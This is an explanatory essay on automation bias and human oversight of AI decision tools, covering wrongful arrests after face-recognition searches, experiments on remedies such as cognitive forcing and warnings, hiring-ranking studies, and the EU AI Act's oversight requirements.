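After a face search, police often show a witness the candidate's photograph among several "fillers", photographs of people who are not suspects. If the witness picks the candidate, the witness seems to have independently confirmed the search result.

When police put a candidate from a face search in a line-up, they are showing the witness someone a computer selected for looking like the culprit. The fillers, the other people in the line-up, should resemble the culprit too, but police don't usually find them by searching millions of faces for the closest likeness. An innocent candidate can therefore be the best match in the line-up. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has represented several people arrested after face searches, calls this a "rigged lineup".

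Suppose that the top candidate has a 36% chance of being the culprit, as in the example above, and that a witness would pick the real culprit 60% of the time. If police had found the suspect in some way unrelated to his looks, the witness might pick him 10% of the time if he were innocent. Being picked would then raise the probability that he was the culprit to 77%. If the witness would pick an innocent lookalike 40% of the time, it would rise only to 46%:

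(0.36 × 0.6) ÷ (0.36 × 0.6 + 0.64 × 0.4) ≈ 0.46

The line-up still adds some evidence, but much less than a detective would think if he treated it as independent of the face search. Independent evidence, such as a payment record or a phone's location, is no more likely to implicate an innocent lookalike than any other innocent person.

In Robert Williams's case, the line-up added even less. Detroit police were investigating a 2018 theft from a Shinola store when a face search returned Williams as a possible match. BridgeDetroit reports that police then showed six photographs to a Shinola employee, who picked Williams. The employee had not been there during the theft. He was trying to identify the man from the security video, the same footage police had used for the search, so he could only give a second opinion on the resemblance.

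### Evidence that police passed over

In November 2023, a man tried to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. Robert Dillon, who was later arrested for it, alleges in his lawsuit that an officer photographed the security footage on a screen with his phone instead of taking a copy, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026). The probe image was grainy, and the man's face was partly in shadow and turned from the camera. Police wrote in a report that the software had identified Dillon with 93% confidence. His case came to court in June 2026, nearly two years after his arrest.

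That figure can't have been the probability that Dillon was the culprit, because that depends partly on whether the culprit was in the database, and nobody can learn that by comparing two faces.

According to the complaint, police already had reasons to doubt the match. The restaurant's manager had recognised the man as a regular customer, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. The investigating officer checked licence plate readers, which had not recorded Dillon's vehicles in Jacksonville Beach within 48 hours of the incident. The man had also collected food ordered in advance, so there was probably an account with a name and payment details, but Dillon alleges that police never asked for those records. His lawyers write in the complaint, quoted in Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*, that the officer left important evidence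 in Dillon's favour out of the arrest warrant application.

Global News' *Florida man sues police over false arrest linked to facial recognition error* reports that a witness picked Dillon from a police line-up. Deputies arrested him at home in August 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges more than two months later, after his lawyer showed that Dillon had been at work that day.

Angela Lipps spent six months in jail after federal officers arrested her in Tennessee in July 2025 over bank thefts in Fargo, North Dakota, about 1,200 miles away. She sued the city and a detective in September 2026. In her complaint, described in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, she says she had never been to North Dakota, no witness from the banks had identified her, and no record placed her in the state. If this is accurate, the detective went from a face search to a warrant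 without any corroborating evidence. She says she had lost her home, her car and her belongings by the time she got out.

Courts have not yet tested Dillon's and Lipps's allegations. Common Dreams reports that at least 15 people in the United States are known to have been wrongfully arrested after a face search. The true number may be higher, because innocent people sometimes plead guilty, and others may never learn that police ran a search. Without a national count of searches, nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases.

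### "An investigative lead only"

Many police forces try to prevent such arrests with a rule that a face match is an investigative lead and never sufficient grounds for an arrest. Detroit adopted this rule in 2019, but in February 2023 its officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, on suspicion of robbery and carjacking after a face search wrongly identified her. They held her for 11 hours, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. The ACLU cites several cases in which the arrested person visibly differed from the suspect, including Woodruff's, because she was pregnant.

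The rule barred an arrest based on the match alone, but an officer could follow its wording and still defeat its purpose by adding a line-up and saying that he had two pieces of evidence. The ACLU of Michigan says in *Facial Recognition* that line-ups based solely on face searches were behind every known wrongful arrest in Detroit that involved a face search.

In other cases, police seem to have ignored the rule altogether. Lipps notes in her complaint that West Fargo, whose police had the software, and the state of North Dakota both barred officers from relying solely on face recognition. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. He says that their policy treated matches only as leads. Prosecutors dropped the case after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank.

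In November 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit against the detective, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge held that the US Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He has not yet decided whether the detective made such an arrest.

These cases show that the rule is not enough by itself, but they don't show how often officers break it. When officers treat a match as a lead and drop it after finding no other evidence, there is no arrest and usually no news story.

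### What Detroit changed

Williams sued Detroit, and in June 2024 the city settled for $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. The settlement also set new rules, described in the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024). Police need independent and reliable evidence against a candidate before they hold a line-up, and a match plus a line-up is never enough for a warrant. Detectives have to document the rest of their evidence and get two supervisors to sign off.

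When police hold a line-up, they must not use the photograph that the search returned or tell the witness about the search. They must show the photographs one at a time, so that the witness is less tempted to pick whoever looks most like the culprit.

Analysts also have to record the quality of the probe image and how many other photographs of the candidate were in the database that the search did not return. If the database held six photographs of a man and the search returned only one, the other five are a reason to doubt the match. Prosecutors receive these records if they charge anyone, so defence lawyers may see them. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

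Detroit police have since made far fewer searches, according to figures from BridgeDetroit and Biometric Update.

| Year | Face searches by Detroit police |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 |
| 2021 | 136 |
| 2023 | 100 |
| 2024 | 28 |
| 2025 | 9 |

The department attributes the fall to the policy changes it made under the settlement in August 2024. These changes probably contributed, but the police chief had already announced tighter rules in August 2023, after Woodruff's case (Fortune, 2024). Bad publicity may also have discouraged officers.

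Fewer searches should mean fewer chances of a wrongful arrest, but the drop doesn't show whether the remaining searches are safer or how many crimes have gone unsolved as a result. The Detroit Police Department told BridgeDetroit that it has no data on how often face recognition has led to an arrest or conviction. Its *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) recorded no searches in breach of policy that year, up to 28 December. That is encouraging, but it is the department's own count and covers only the searches, while the worst mistakes in these cases came afterwards.

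One of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead, compared with about 60% of searches in 2020. Nine searches are too few to conclude much from, but they show that a search can end without a suspect.

### Is the software at fault?

Biometric Update holds that face recognition works and can be useful if police follow the rules. There is a good case for this. The software did not stop the officers in Jacksonville Beach from asking for the payment records. Michigan State Police, who run searches for other forces, argue that a ban would leave examiners to compare images by hand, making investigations longer and more expensive. Biometric Update also reports that the most accurate algorithms now show very small differences between demographic groups in US government tests.

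Ramis Wadood, an ACLU lawyer, told BridgeDetroit that police shouldn't run any face searches, because the technology is unreliable, especially for people with darker skin. Biometric Update acknowledges that government testers found most algorithms more likely to misidentify people with darker skin, women and the elderly. All three people known to have been wrongfully arrested after a face search in Detroit are Black. Police can't assume that their algorithm is one of the best, or that it will be as accurate on a poorly lit video still as it was in testing.

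Police practice seems to explain better than the software why these suspects were jailed, but they became suspects because of the software. Without the search, police in Jacksonville Beach would have had no reason to consider a man who lived 300 miles away. More accurate software would help a lot. If it made one false match per 10 million comparisons instead of one per million, a search of 10 million faces would produce about one false candidate instead of ten, and a candidate picked at random would have about a 31% chance of being the culprit instead of 4%. But that candidate would still probably be innocent, and an innocent candidate might look even more like the culprit.

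## What makes people check a ranking before they act on it?

Detroit police had a rule that a face match was only a lead, but officers still arrested Porcha Woodruff. Under the rule, officers were supposed to look for other evidence, but it didn't make looking easier or change what they saw first. Researchers have tested remedies that make checking easier or change what people see first, mostly with AI systems that give a single suggestion. A good remedy makes people reject more wrong advice without rejecting much more right advice, and is cheap enough for an employer to keep using.

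### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who form a view before they see the advice can compare the two, and any disagreement gives them a reason to look again. Making people decide first is a form of "cognitive forcing", which means interrupting a decision so that people have to think it through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to aviation and medicine, where professionals use checklists or have to consider an alternative before they accept a diagnosis.

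In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) analysed the choices of 199 crowd workers. For each pictured meal, workers had to remove the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and pick a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI chose the wrong ingredient to remove a quarter of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation. In the three forcing designs, workers had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often workers removed the right ingredient.

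| | No AI | AI's suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing raised accuracy more than threefold when the AI was wrong, and it cut the share of answers that repeated the AI's mistake from 64% to 48%. People would still have done much better on those questions without the AI.

Forcing barely changed overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and 67% of the time with forcing. Because most of the suggestions were right, this small loss nearly cancelled the large gain on the wrong ones. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that forcing makes people rely less on correct advice.

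At these rates, forcing would raise overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about 21% of the time. If the AI was wrong 5% of the time, accuracy would fall from about 69% to 65%. These are rough estimates, since chance could explain a loss as small as five points. But they suggest using forcing where following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice, as when police arrest someone.

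Forcing designs are also unpopular. Buçinca and colleagues found that participants thought these designs were more complex, and that people who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A provider that chooses designs by asking users which they prefer could easily pick the one that protects users least. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Louise David and colleagues at Radboud University analysed more than 100 studies and found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks.

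Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three forcing designs, so their experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, isolated the effect of judging before seeing an AI's assessment. They asked 150 people to read witness statements in three criminal cases and rate the probability of each defendant's guilt as high, medium or low. The AI's assessment agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. In the third case, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first.

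Most of this advantage disappeared once the people who had judged first saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change it. Only 43.2% of them then gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% at the same step among those who had seen the assessment first, and chance could easily explain the difference. Wrong advice can do harm just by making people unsure of a correct judgement. Of the 150 participants, only 25 adopted the AI's verdict, while 58 gave the right answer and 67 settled on "medium".

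Agudo and colleagues point out that public agencies usually show officials a system's advice before the officials form their own view. In Catalonia, a system called RisCanvi estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, and officials then confirm or modify its rating. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only about two in ten of the prisoners it rates as high-risk reoffend. These figures don't prove over-reliance, because most of the ratings may be low ones that are correct. But officials who never have to form their own view are poorly placed to notice the wrong ones.

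Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs failed particularly among people with a low "need for cognition", which means they get little enjoyment from effortful thinking. In the meal experiment, forcing helped such people when they only had to spot the right ingredient to remove, but it had no clear benefit on the full task.

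Deciding first is also hard with a long list. The recruiter can't judge 200 applicants before opening the ranking without doing the work the software was supposed to save her. She could instead write down the job's requirements before she sees the ranking, or assess five random applications before looking up their ranks. Either would give her something to compare the ranking with, though these experiments didn't test exactly these methods.

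### Explanations that make checking quicker

Explanations often make an AI's advice more convincing without helping people spot bad reasoning. Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people rarely work through each explanation and instead treat its presence as a sign that the system is competent.

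*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* offers a way to reconcile this with more encouraging results. It treats checking as a trade-off between effort and benefit, so an explanation should help if it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile. *AI Watchdog* summarises the evidence from five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. For example, finding the way out of a maze may take minutes, but anyone can follow a line that someone else has drawn and see whether it crosses a wall.

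By this standard, many explanations in hiring software are useless. If the software gives "strong leadership" as the reason for a high rank, the recruiter has to read the whole CV to check this, just as she would without the explanation. If it shows her the line in which the applicant lists the required licence, she can check it in seconds. Highlighting doubtful numbers probably helped in the second car experiment because people could see which figure to look up. But even an excellent explanation of why one applicant ranks second won't help her discover that the applicant ranked 57th is better.

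Romeo and Conti found in their review that explanations are often not enough to reduce automation bias. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, cite a 2024 meta-analysis in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. We would expect this result if explanations help on some tasks and do harm on others.

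Showing people part of a solution is a compromise between explaining the answer and forcing them to think it through. In *AI Watchdog*, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw a partial solution than when they saw no explanation, and less still when they saw the complete solution. Leaving out steps may make people think harder, but it also gives them less to check.

### Warning people that the system makes mistakes

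A warning takes almost no effort to add, so even a small benefit would justify it. Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments. Volunteers imagined that they were clinicians and classified pictures of tissue as healthy or diseased according to whether most of the cells were dark or light. An AI suggested an answer for 60 pictures and was wrong about 10, all of which had the same 60–40 mix of colours. The volunteers then classified 25 more pictures without the AI.

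In the first experiment, one group learned beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. The other two experiments used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives error rates for the kind of picture the AI got wrong. Figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

| Experiment | Using the AI: warned / not warned | Afterwards, without it: warned / not warned |
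|---|---|---|
| First (175 people) | 13% / 29% | 7% / 19% |
| Second (198 people) | 17% / 30% | 14% / 28% |
| Third (243 people) | 32% / 35% | 15% / 24% |

The third experiment used the same warning as the second, but the warning had almost no effect while people were using the AI. People who never had the AI's help got 4% of these pictures wrong in the first phase, while those who had the AI and a warning made eight times as many errors.

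Vicente and Matute recommend telling users how often a system is wrong instead of how often it is right. This is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. In the first experiment, a third group, told that 80% of the recommendations were correct, had an error rate of 20%, compared with 13% for the group told that 20% were wrong. The difference was not statistically significant.

They also conclude that a warning helps stop people from repeating the AI's mistakes once they work alone. The second experiment supports this. In the third, unwarned people did significantly worse in the final phase than people who had never used the AI, while warned people did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

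Warnings may have so little effect because people already know that the AI makes mistakes. In the third experiment, more than 80% of the people in both AI groups said they had noticed mistakes, and they estimated the AI's error rate at about 20%, close to the actual 16.7%. People who know that one suggestion in six is wrong still have to find out which one. The warning also did little harm, since in the first experiment it made no clear difference to accuracy on the pictures that the AI got right.

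### Holding people to account

An employer could hold the recruiter accountable for her decisions, in the hope that she will check more carefully. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of accountability in a classic experiment, published in 2000, that used a simulated flight task. Participants who had to account for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of omission and commission. Accountability for something else, such as responding quickly, did not have the same benefit.

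Whether people check a ranking therefore depends partly on what they have to answer for. The recruiter has little reason to read further down the list if her manager asks only whether the new employee worked out. Following the ranking will usually produce a decent hire, she can blame the software if it doesn't, and nobody will ask about the applicant ranked 57th. If her manager asks how many applications she read and why she stopped, she also has to answer for the ones she skipped.

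The evidence that accountability makes people check AI output is weak. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect in the experiment by Mosier and colleagues, and telling users of the mock recruitment dashboard that they would have to justify their choice made little difference. Both interventions were fairly mild, and a message on a screen puts much less pressure on people than a manager who will actually ask them for their reasons.

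Paying people for accuracy doesn't seem to help much either. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, in which 2,784 crowd workers checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some could earn a bonus for accuracy, but it had no consistent effect on their performance. Attitude to AI was the strongest predictor of how well people did, so an organisation could choose reviewers who are sceptical of AI, although they may do less well on tasks where the AI is nearly always right.

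In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people let more errors through when correcting them took extra work. This should worry employers who ask for written reasons only when someone overrules the software. That rule makes agreeing the easier option, though employers may think of it as a form of accountability. The screen that Agudo and colleagues modelled on real public-sector systems has the same fault on a smaller scale, because accepting the AI's rating takes one click and changing it takes another choice. An employer who wants reasons should ask for them whether people accept or overrule the software, or in a random sample of all decisions.

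### Changing the list

The remedies so far are meant to change how people respond to the ranking, not the ranking itself. A provider could instead hide the scores, shuffle the order, or replace the ranking with an unranked group.

Hiding scores may have little effect on its own, since the scores in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment didn't change which face people picked. Changing the order has a stronger effect on what people look at, but it can also make them miss useful information, as it did for the students who unknowingly got Google's results in reverse order.

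The software could keep some of the benefit of ranking by giving the recruiter its top 20 applicants in random order and telling her that the order is random. She would have no reason to favour the first over the twentieth, and at three minutes each she could read them all in an hour. Requiring her to record a verdict on each would also help, since fingerprint examiners who had to do so showed no overall effect of position. Neither measure would help applicants ranked below the top 20, such as number 57.

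*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues for a larger change, which is to withhold the recommendation. It objects that even forcing designs are built around a recommendation and explain only the machine's own choice. Without one, people have to weigh several options against each other, which is what good decision support should help with. For the recruiter, this could mean software that finds the evidence for each requirement in every CV and leaves the comparison to her. The paper's case is theoretical, and the extra reading would be a serious burden with 200 applicants.

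For face searches, the most useful change may be for the software to return an empty list when no face is similar enough. Reviewers can already answer "none of them", but most of Stewart and Kukucka's participants picked an innocent man anyway. An empty list would leave them nobody to pick. However, police would miss some culprits whose photographs score badly, and a strict threshold wouldn't protect an innocent person who closely resembles the culprit.

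A list can also include a random sample of the results it would normally leave out. Suppose that 5 of the 190 applicants the recruiter didn't read are better than the one she hired. If the software adds ten of the 190 at random to her reading, she has about a 24% chance of seeing at least one of the five, so the extra half hour of reading is unlikely to improve any one hire. But if the same is true of every vacancy, the chance of finding at least one such applicant over ten vacancies is about 94%. The sample is therefore a good way to find out whether the software is ranking strong applicants too low, provided that somebody keeps the results.

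### Training, early failures and planted errors

Training is the remedy organisations can introduce most easily, and some laws require it, but a doctor who understands automation bias can still fail to recognise it in a particular case. Buçinca and colleagues cite research on medical diagnosis in which intervening at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than teaching clinicians about bias. In the trial that Sánchez describes, planted errors misled physicians even after 20 hours of AI training.

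People may learn more from seeing the system fail. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI make mistakes at the start were less inclined to follow its advice later. According to Beck and colleagues, people who see a system's strengths before its weaknesses rely on it more and make more errors. A sales demonstration that shows only successes probably has that effect. An organisation could start its training with real failures instead, but people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes sometimes avoid it even when it does better than they do.

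Airports test baggage screeners on the job. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, and screeners find out afterwards whether they missed one. An employer could do the same by placing a strong fictitious application at number 57 in a recruiter's ranked list. The recruiter would then learn if she had missed a good candidate, which her normal work almost never shows her. Dror and Wertheim added test lists to fingerprint examiners' casework without telling the examiners, so planting cases in professional work is feasible.

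Planted errors also make the system seem less reliable than it is. If the software makes a serious mistake in 1% of lists and the employer plants one in another 5%, the recruiter will encounter errors six times as often as she otherwise would. She will probably check more, but also reject more good advice. That trade-off may be worthwhile in a face search. The organisation also has to remove every planted case before anyone acts on it.

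### Who can introduce each remedy

| Remedy | Effect on over-reliance | Main cost | Evidence | Who can introduce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding first and other forcing designs | Often reduces it, sometimes no effect | Time, annoyance, some right advice refused | Moderate, with mixed results | Provider or organisation; user on short lists |
| Explanations | Reduce it if they make checking quick, otherwise may increase it | False reassurance | Moderate | Provider |
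| Warnings | Clear reduction in two of three experiments | Very low | Weak to moderate | Provider or organisation |
| Accountability for accuracy | Reduced it in one early experiment, little effect in others | Record-keeping | Weak, especially for AI | Organisation |
| Bonuses for accuracy | No consistent effect | Money | One large experiment | Organisation |
| Making it as easy to reject advice as to accept it | Probably reduces it | Low | One large experiment, indirect | Provider or organisation |
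| Hidden scores, unranked groups, empty lists | Uncertain | More reading, useful information lost | Indirect | Provider |
| Random sample of unread options | Reveals omissions over time | About half an hour per vacancy | Calculation only | Organisation; user if she has time |
| Training | Probably small on its own | Staff time | Weak | Organisation |
| Early or planted errors | Early errors reduce it; planted ones may | Some right advice refused | Indirect | Organisation, with the provider's help |

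The recruiter can introduce few of these measures herself. She can write down her criteria before she opens the list, and she can read a few applications from further down if her employer gives her the time. She can't make the software show its evidence, hold back its scores or return an unranked group. She can't plant errors in her own work either, since she would know where they were.

Her employer has more power than she does, but much of it depends on what the provider sells. An employer can ask for a trial on its own past vacancies, or refuse to buy software that makes overruling the ranking harder than accepting it. If it instead chooses a system that shows the ranking first, lets her accept it with one click and requires a written reason for anything else, it has good reason, based on the experiments, to expect that she will miss the system's mistakes.

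## What must a person with the final say be able to do?

An employer that uses hiring software can say that a person makes every final decision, but that protects applicants only if the recruiter has more than a "reject" button.

### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from what oversight is for, which they take to be mainly reducing risk. They argue that a person can do this only if she meets four conditions:

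- **Causal power:** she can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough to recognise a risk and to see what would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** she can decide what to do and carry it out, which includes keeping her mind on the job.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk.

The recruiter has causal power over the applicants on her screen because she can pass over the second-ranked applicant and hire the ninth. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence, such as a stop button that doesn't work. Her "reject" button would be a pseudo-option if her manager routinely reinstated the software's choice.

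Epistemic access is harder. She needs to know what raises an applicant's rank, how often the system ranks good applicants low, and how many people it removed before she opened the list, though she doesn't have to understand the code. She can't learn any of this from the CVs.

Sterz and colleagues illustrate self-control with someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. A recruiter on her hundredth application has a similar problem. Her intentions can also conflict. If she must both invite only the best candidates and guard against unfairness, she may have to choose between an applicant with a high score and one whom the software seems to have treated unfairly.

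Meeting one condition well doesn't make up for failing to meet another. For example, a conscientious recruiter with plenty of time still can't help an applicant the software never shows her.

How much knowledge or power is enough depends on the setting, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave this vague. That is reasonable in a definition, but it makes it easy to claim that someone meets the conditions and hard to check. The British mammogram readers could overrule the AI tool, could see the whole image and knew how to read it, so an inspector with a checklist would probably have judged that they met the conditions. Yet when they used the tool, they detected far fewer of the cancers it missed than when they read the images alone.

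### Applicants who never reach the screen

The recruiter can reject a bad applicant after reading just that application, but she can't reinstate a good applicant whom the software removed until she finds out that he applied.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 40 of them would do it well. The software shows the person with the final say 200 applicants, including 30 of those 40. If she reads all 200 applications and never makes a mistake, she will find those 30, or 75% of the good applicants. More care can't raise that figure, because the other ten aren't on her list. She needs a way to find applicants the software left out, such as a record of who was removed and why, or a search tool that doesn't use the ranking.

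Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled over 27 months. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 candidates. The recruiters could use or ignore this list, and either way they could run their own searches of more than 180,000 CVs. They then contacted the people they thought suitable.

Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance by dividing women's selection rate by men's, so a value of 1 means equal rates.

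| Candidates | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| Software's top choices, where recruiters used the list | 0.71 |
| Contacted from the list | 0.79 |
| Contacted after the recruiters' own further searches | 0.88 |
| All contacted, where recruiters used the list | 0.85 |
| All contacted, where recruiters ignored the list | 0.81 |

Recruiters narrowed the gap when they chose from the list, and the candidates they found by searching further were even more balanced. A recruiter who could only accept or reject the software's suggestions could not have found those additional candidates.

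The last two rows compare less reliably because recruiters decided when to use the list, often based on the industry or how difficult the vacancy looked. The ratios also compare the people selected with everyone in the database, qualified or not, so a ratio closer to 1 doesn't prove that the recruiters chose better candidates. One of the two authors works at Jobindex.

### Time, attention and skill

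Suppose an organisation gives a reviewer 500 cases in an eight-hour day. Even without a break, she has about 58 seconds per case. If each case is a list of ten candidates, she has less than six seconds for each.

If a proper check takes five minutes, a reviewer can do 96 a day, about one-fifth of the 500 cases. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, 25 of the 500 cases contain an error, and a random 96 would include about five of them. Checking all 500 in a day would take more than five reviewers.

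Sterz and colleagues suggest using a second tool to pick out the cases that need a person's attention, for example by setting aside applicants whom the software had clearly assessed fairly. This would save time, but the reviewer would depend on the second tool too, and wouldn't see the cases it had wrongly cleared.

Even with enough time, people may pay less attention as the software improves. Kaya and Bogers cite research by Dell'Acqua, who described this as "falling asleep at the wheel". In that research, experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when the AI was better.

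Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further and argue that long use of AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They focus on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks and ask the user to approve some of the steps. After enough requests, users stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also get less practice at looking for evidence and questioning conclusions. People who learn a job with AI may never acquire those skills.

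Some of the research that Mitchell and colleagues cite shows people taking shortcuts while using AI, not a lasting loss of ability. Experienced programmers, for instance, assumed that an agent would do what its plan described. Studies of people working without the AI afterwards would give better evidence of lost skill. The study of Polish endoscopists did this, but it had no control group. Mitchell and colleagues present their claim as a position to argue for. It is plausible for recruiters, but nobody has shown that ranked lists make them worse at reading CVs.

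One recommendation is that organisations rotate overseers, train them to notice fatigue and preserve their skill at the underlying task. For example, a recruiter could handle one vacancy in twenty without the ranking. If that vacancy drew 200 applications, reading them all at three minutes each would take ten hours, or an average of half an hour per vacancy across all twenty. This would keep her in practice and let her employer compare her choices with the software's.

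Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers commonly train AI on people's responses, so careless approvals could reinforce a system's mistakes. Clicks create a similar loop in web search.

### When the organisation rewards agreement

An overseer who has the power, knowledge and time to disagree may still have an incentive not to. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight published in 2026, warns that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly instead of examining it.

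A dispute over American nursing-home care provides an example of such a target. nH Predict is software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. It gives a single estimate rather than a ranked list, but its users face the same choice of whether to follow the system. In November 2023, the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, had told employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the software's estimates.

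For a patient with an estimated stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average across many patients, an employee who allowed one patient extra days would have to shorten other patients' stays to compensate. Either way, if an employee judged that a patient needed another week, her judgement would conflict with her target.

The estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth that month, alleging that it had used nH Predict to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. They claimed more than 90% of denials were reversed on appeal. That figure doesn't show the software's error rate, because very few patients appealed and those who did probably had stronger cases than most. UnitedHealth says the software is a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed several claims but let those based on the insurance contract proceed,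 without deciding whether the allegations were true.

UnitedHealth's defence that the estimate was a guide depends on whether employees were free in practice to depart from it. If they risked their jobs by doing so, they had the formal power to depart from the estimate but were under pressure to follow it.

### Do overseers correct discrimination?

Lawmakers often rely on human oversight to prevent discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether this works in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times each. Some worked alone, while others had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly,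 Germans, or from a "fair" AI that took no account of gender or nationality. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned them that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two systems equally often, 55% of the time, according to a conference abstract by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. With only two applicants to choose from, a coin toss would match the AI's advice about half the time, so participants agreed with it only slightly more often than chance. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) accordingly reported that overseers had largely ignored the advice. Its later account (2025) emphasised that they were as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one. The warning evidently didn't make them more suspicious of the biased advice.

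A person with the final say can correct a biased system, but can also override a fair one because of their own bias. Oversight didn't prevent discrimination by the generic AI. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because participants also had their own preferences. Germans tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians preferred Italians.

Participants' motives also mattered. They earned more if the applicant they chose performed well, but nothing extra for being fair. In interviews, they said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI.

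Recruiters narrowed the gender gap at Jobindex, but overseers in this experiment did not prevent discrimination. One possible reason is that Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender from its recruiters, while Gaudeul and colleagues showed participants each applicant's gender and nationality. Another is that Jobindex recruiters could search for other candidates. The two studies differ in too many ways to establish the cause, but an employer could test the first explanation by hiding candidates' personal details from some of its recruiters.

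An overseer may also be unable to see discrimination in a single decision. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people chose three of five candidates to interview, sometimes with racially biased AI recommendations. Four of the candidates were equally qualified men, two of them white and two from one other racial group. Someone who picked both white men and one of the others would have made no identifiable mistake, since all four were equally qualified. The bias would show only if the same thing happened over many vacancies, which the employer can check by adding up the decisions but a recruiter with a single list can't.

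### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act treats software that ranks job applicants as "high-risk". The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives that article of the Act as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must build in oversight measures where feasible, identify measures for the organisation using the system to carry out, or both.

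These measures must enable overseers to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for faults, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which lawmakers named explicitly and considered a particular concern when a system gives information or recommendations for a person's decision, as a ranked list does.

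The Act doesn't require people to be free of automation bias, and the third warning experiment by Vicente and Matute suggests that awareness may not reduce it much. A provider that displayed a reminder about the bias could perhaps argue that it had met this part of Article 14, but it would still have to show that people could oversee the system effectively, which is the article's main requirement.

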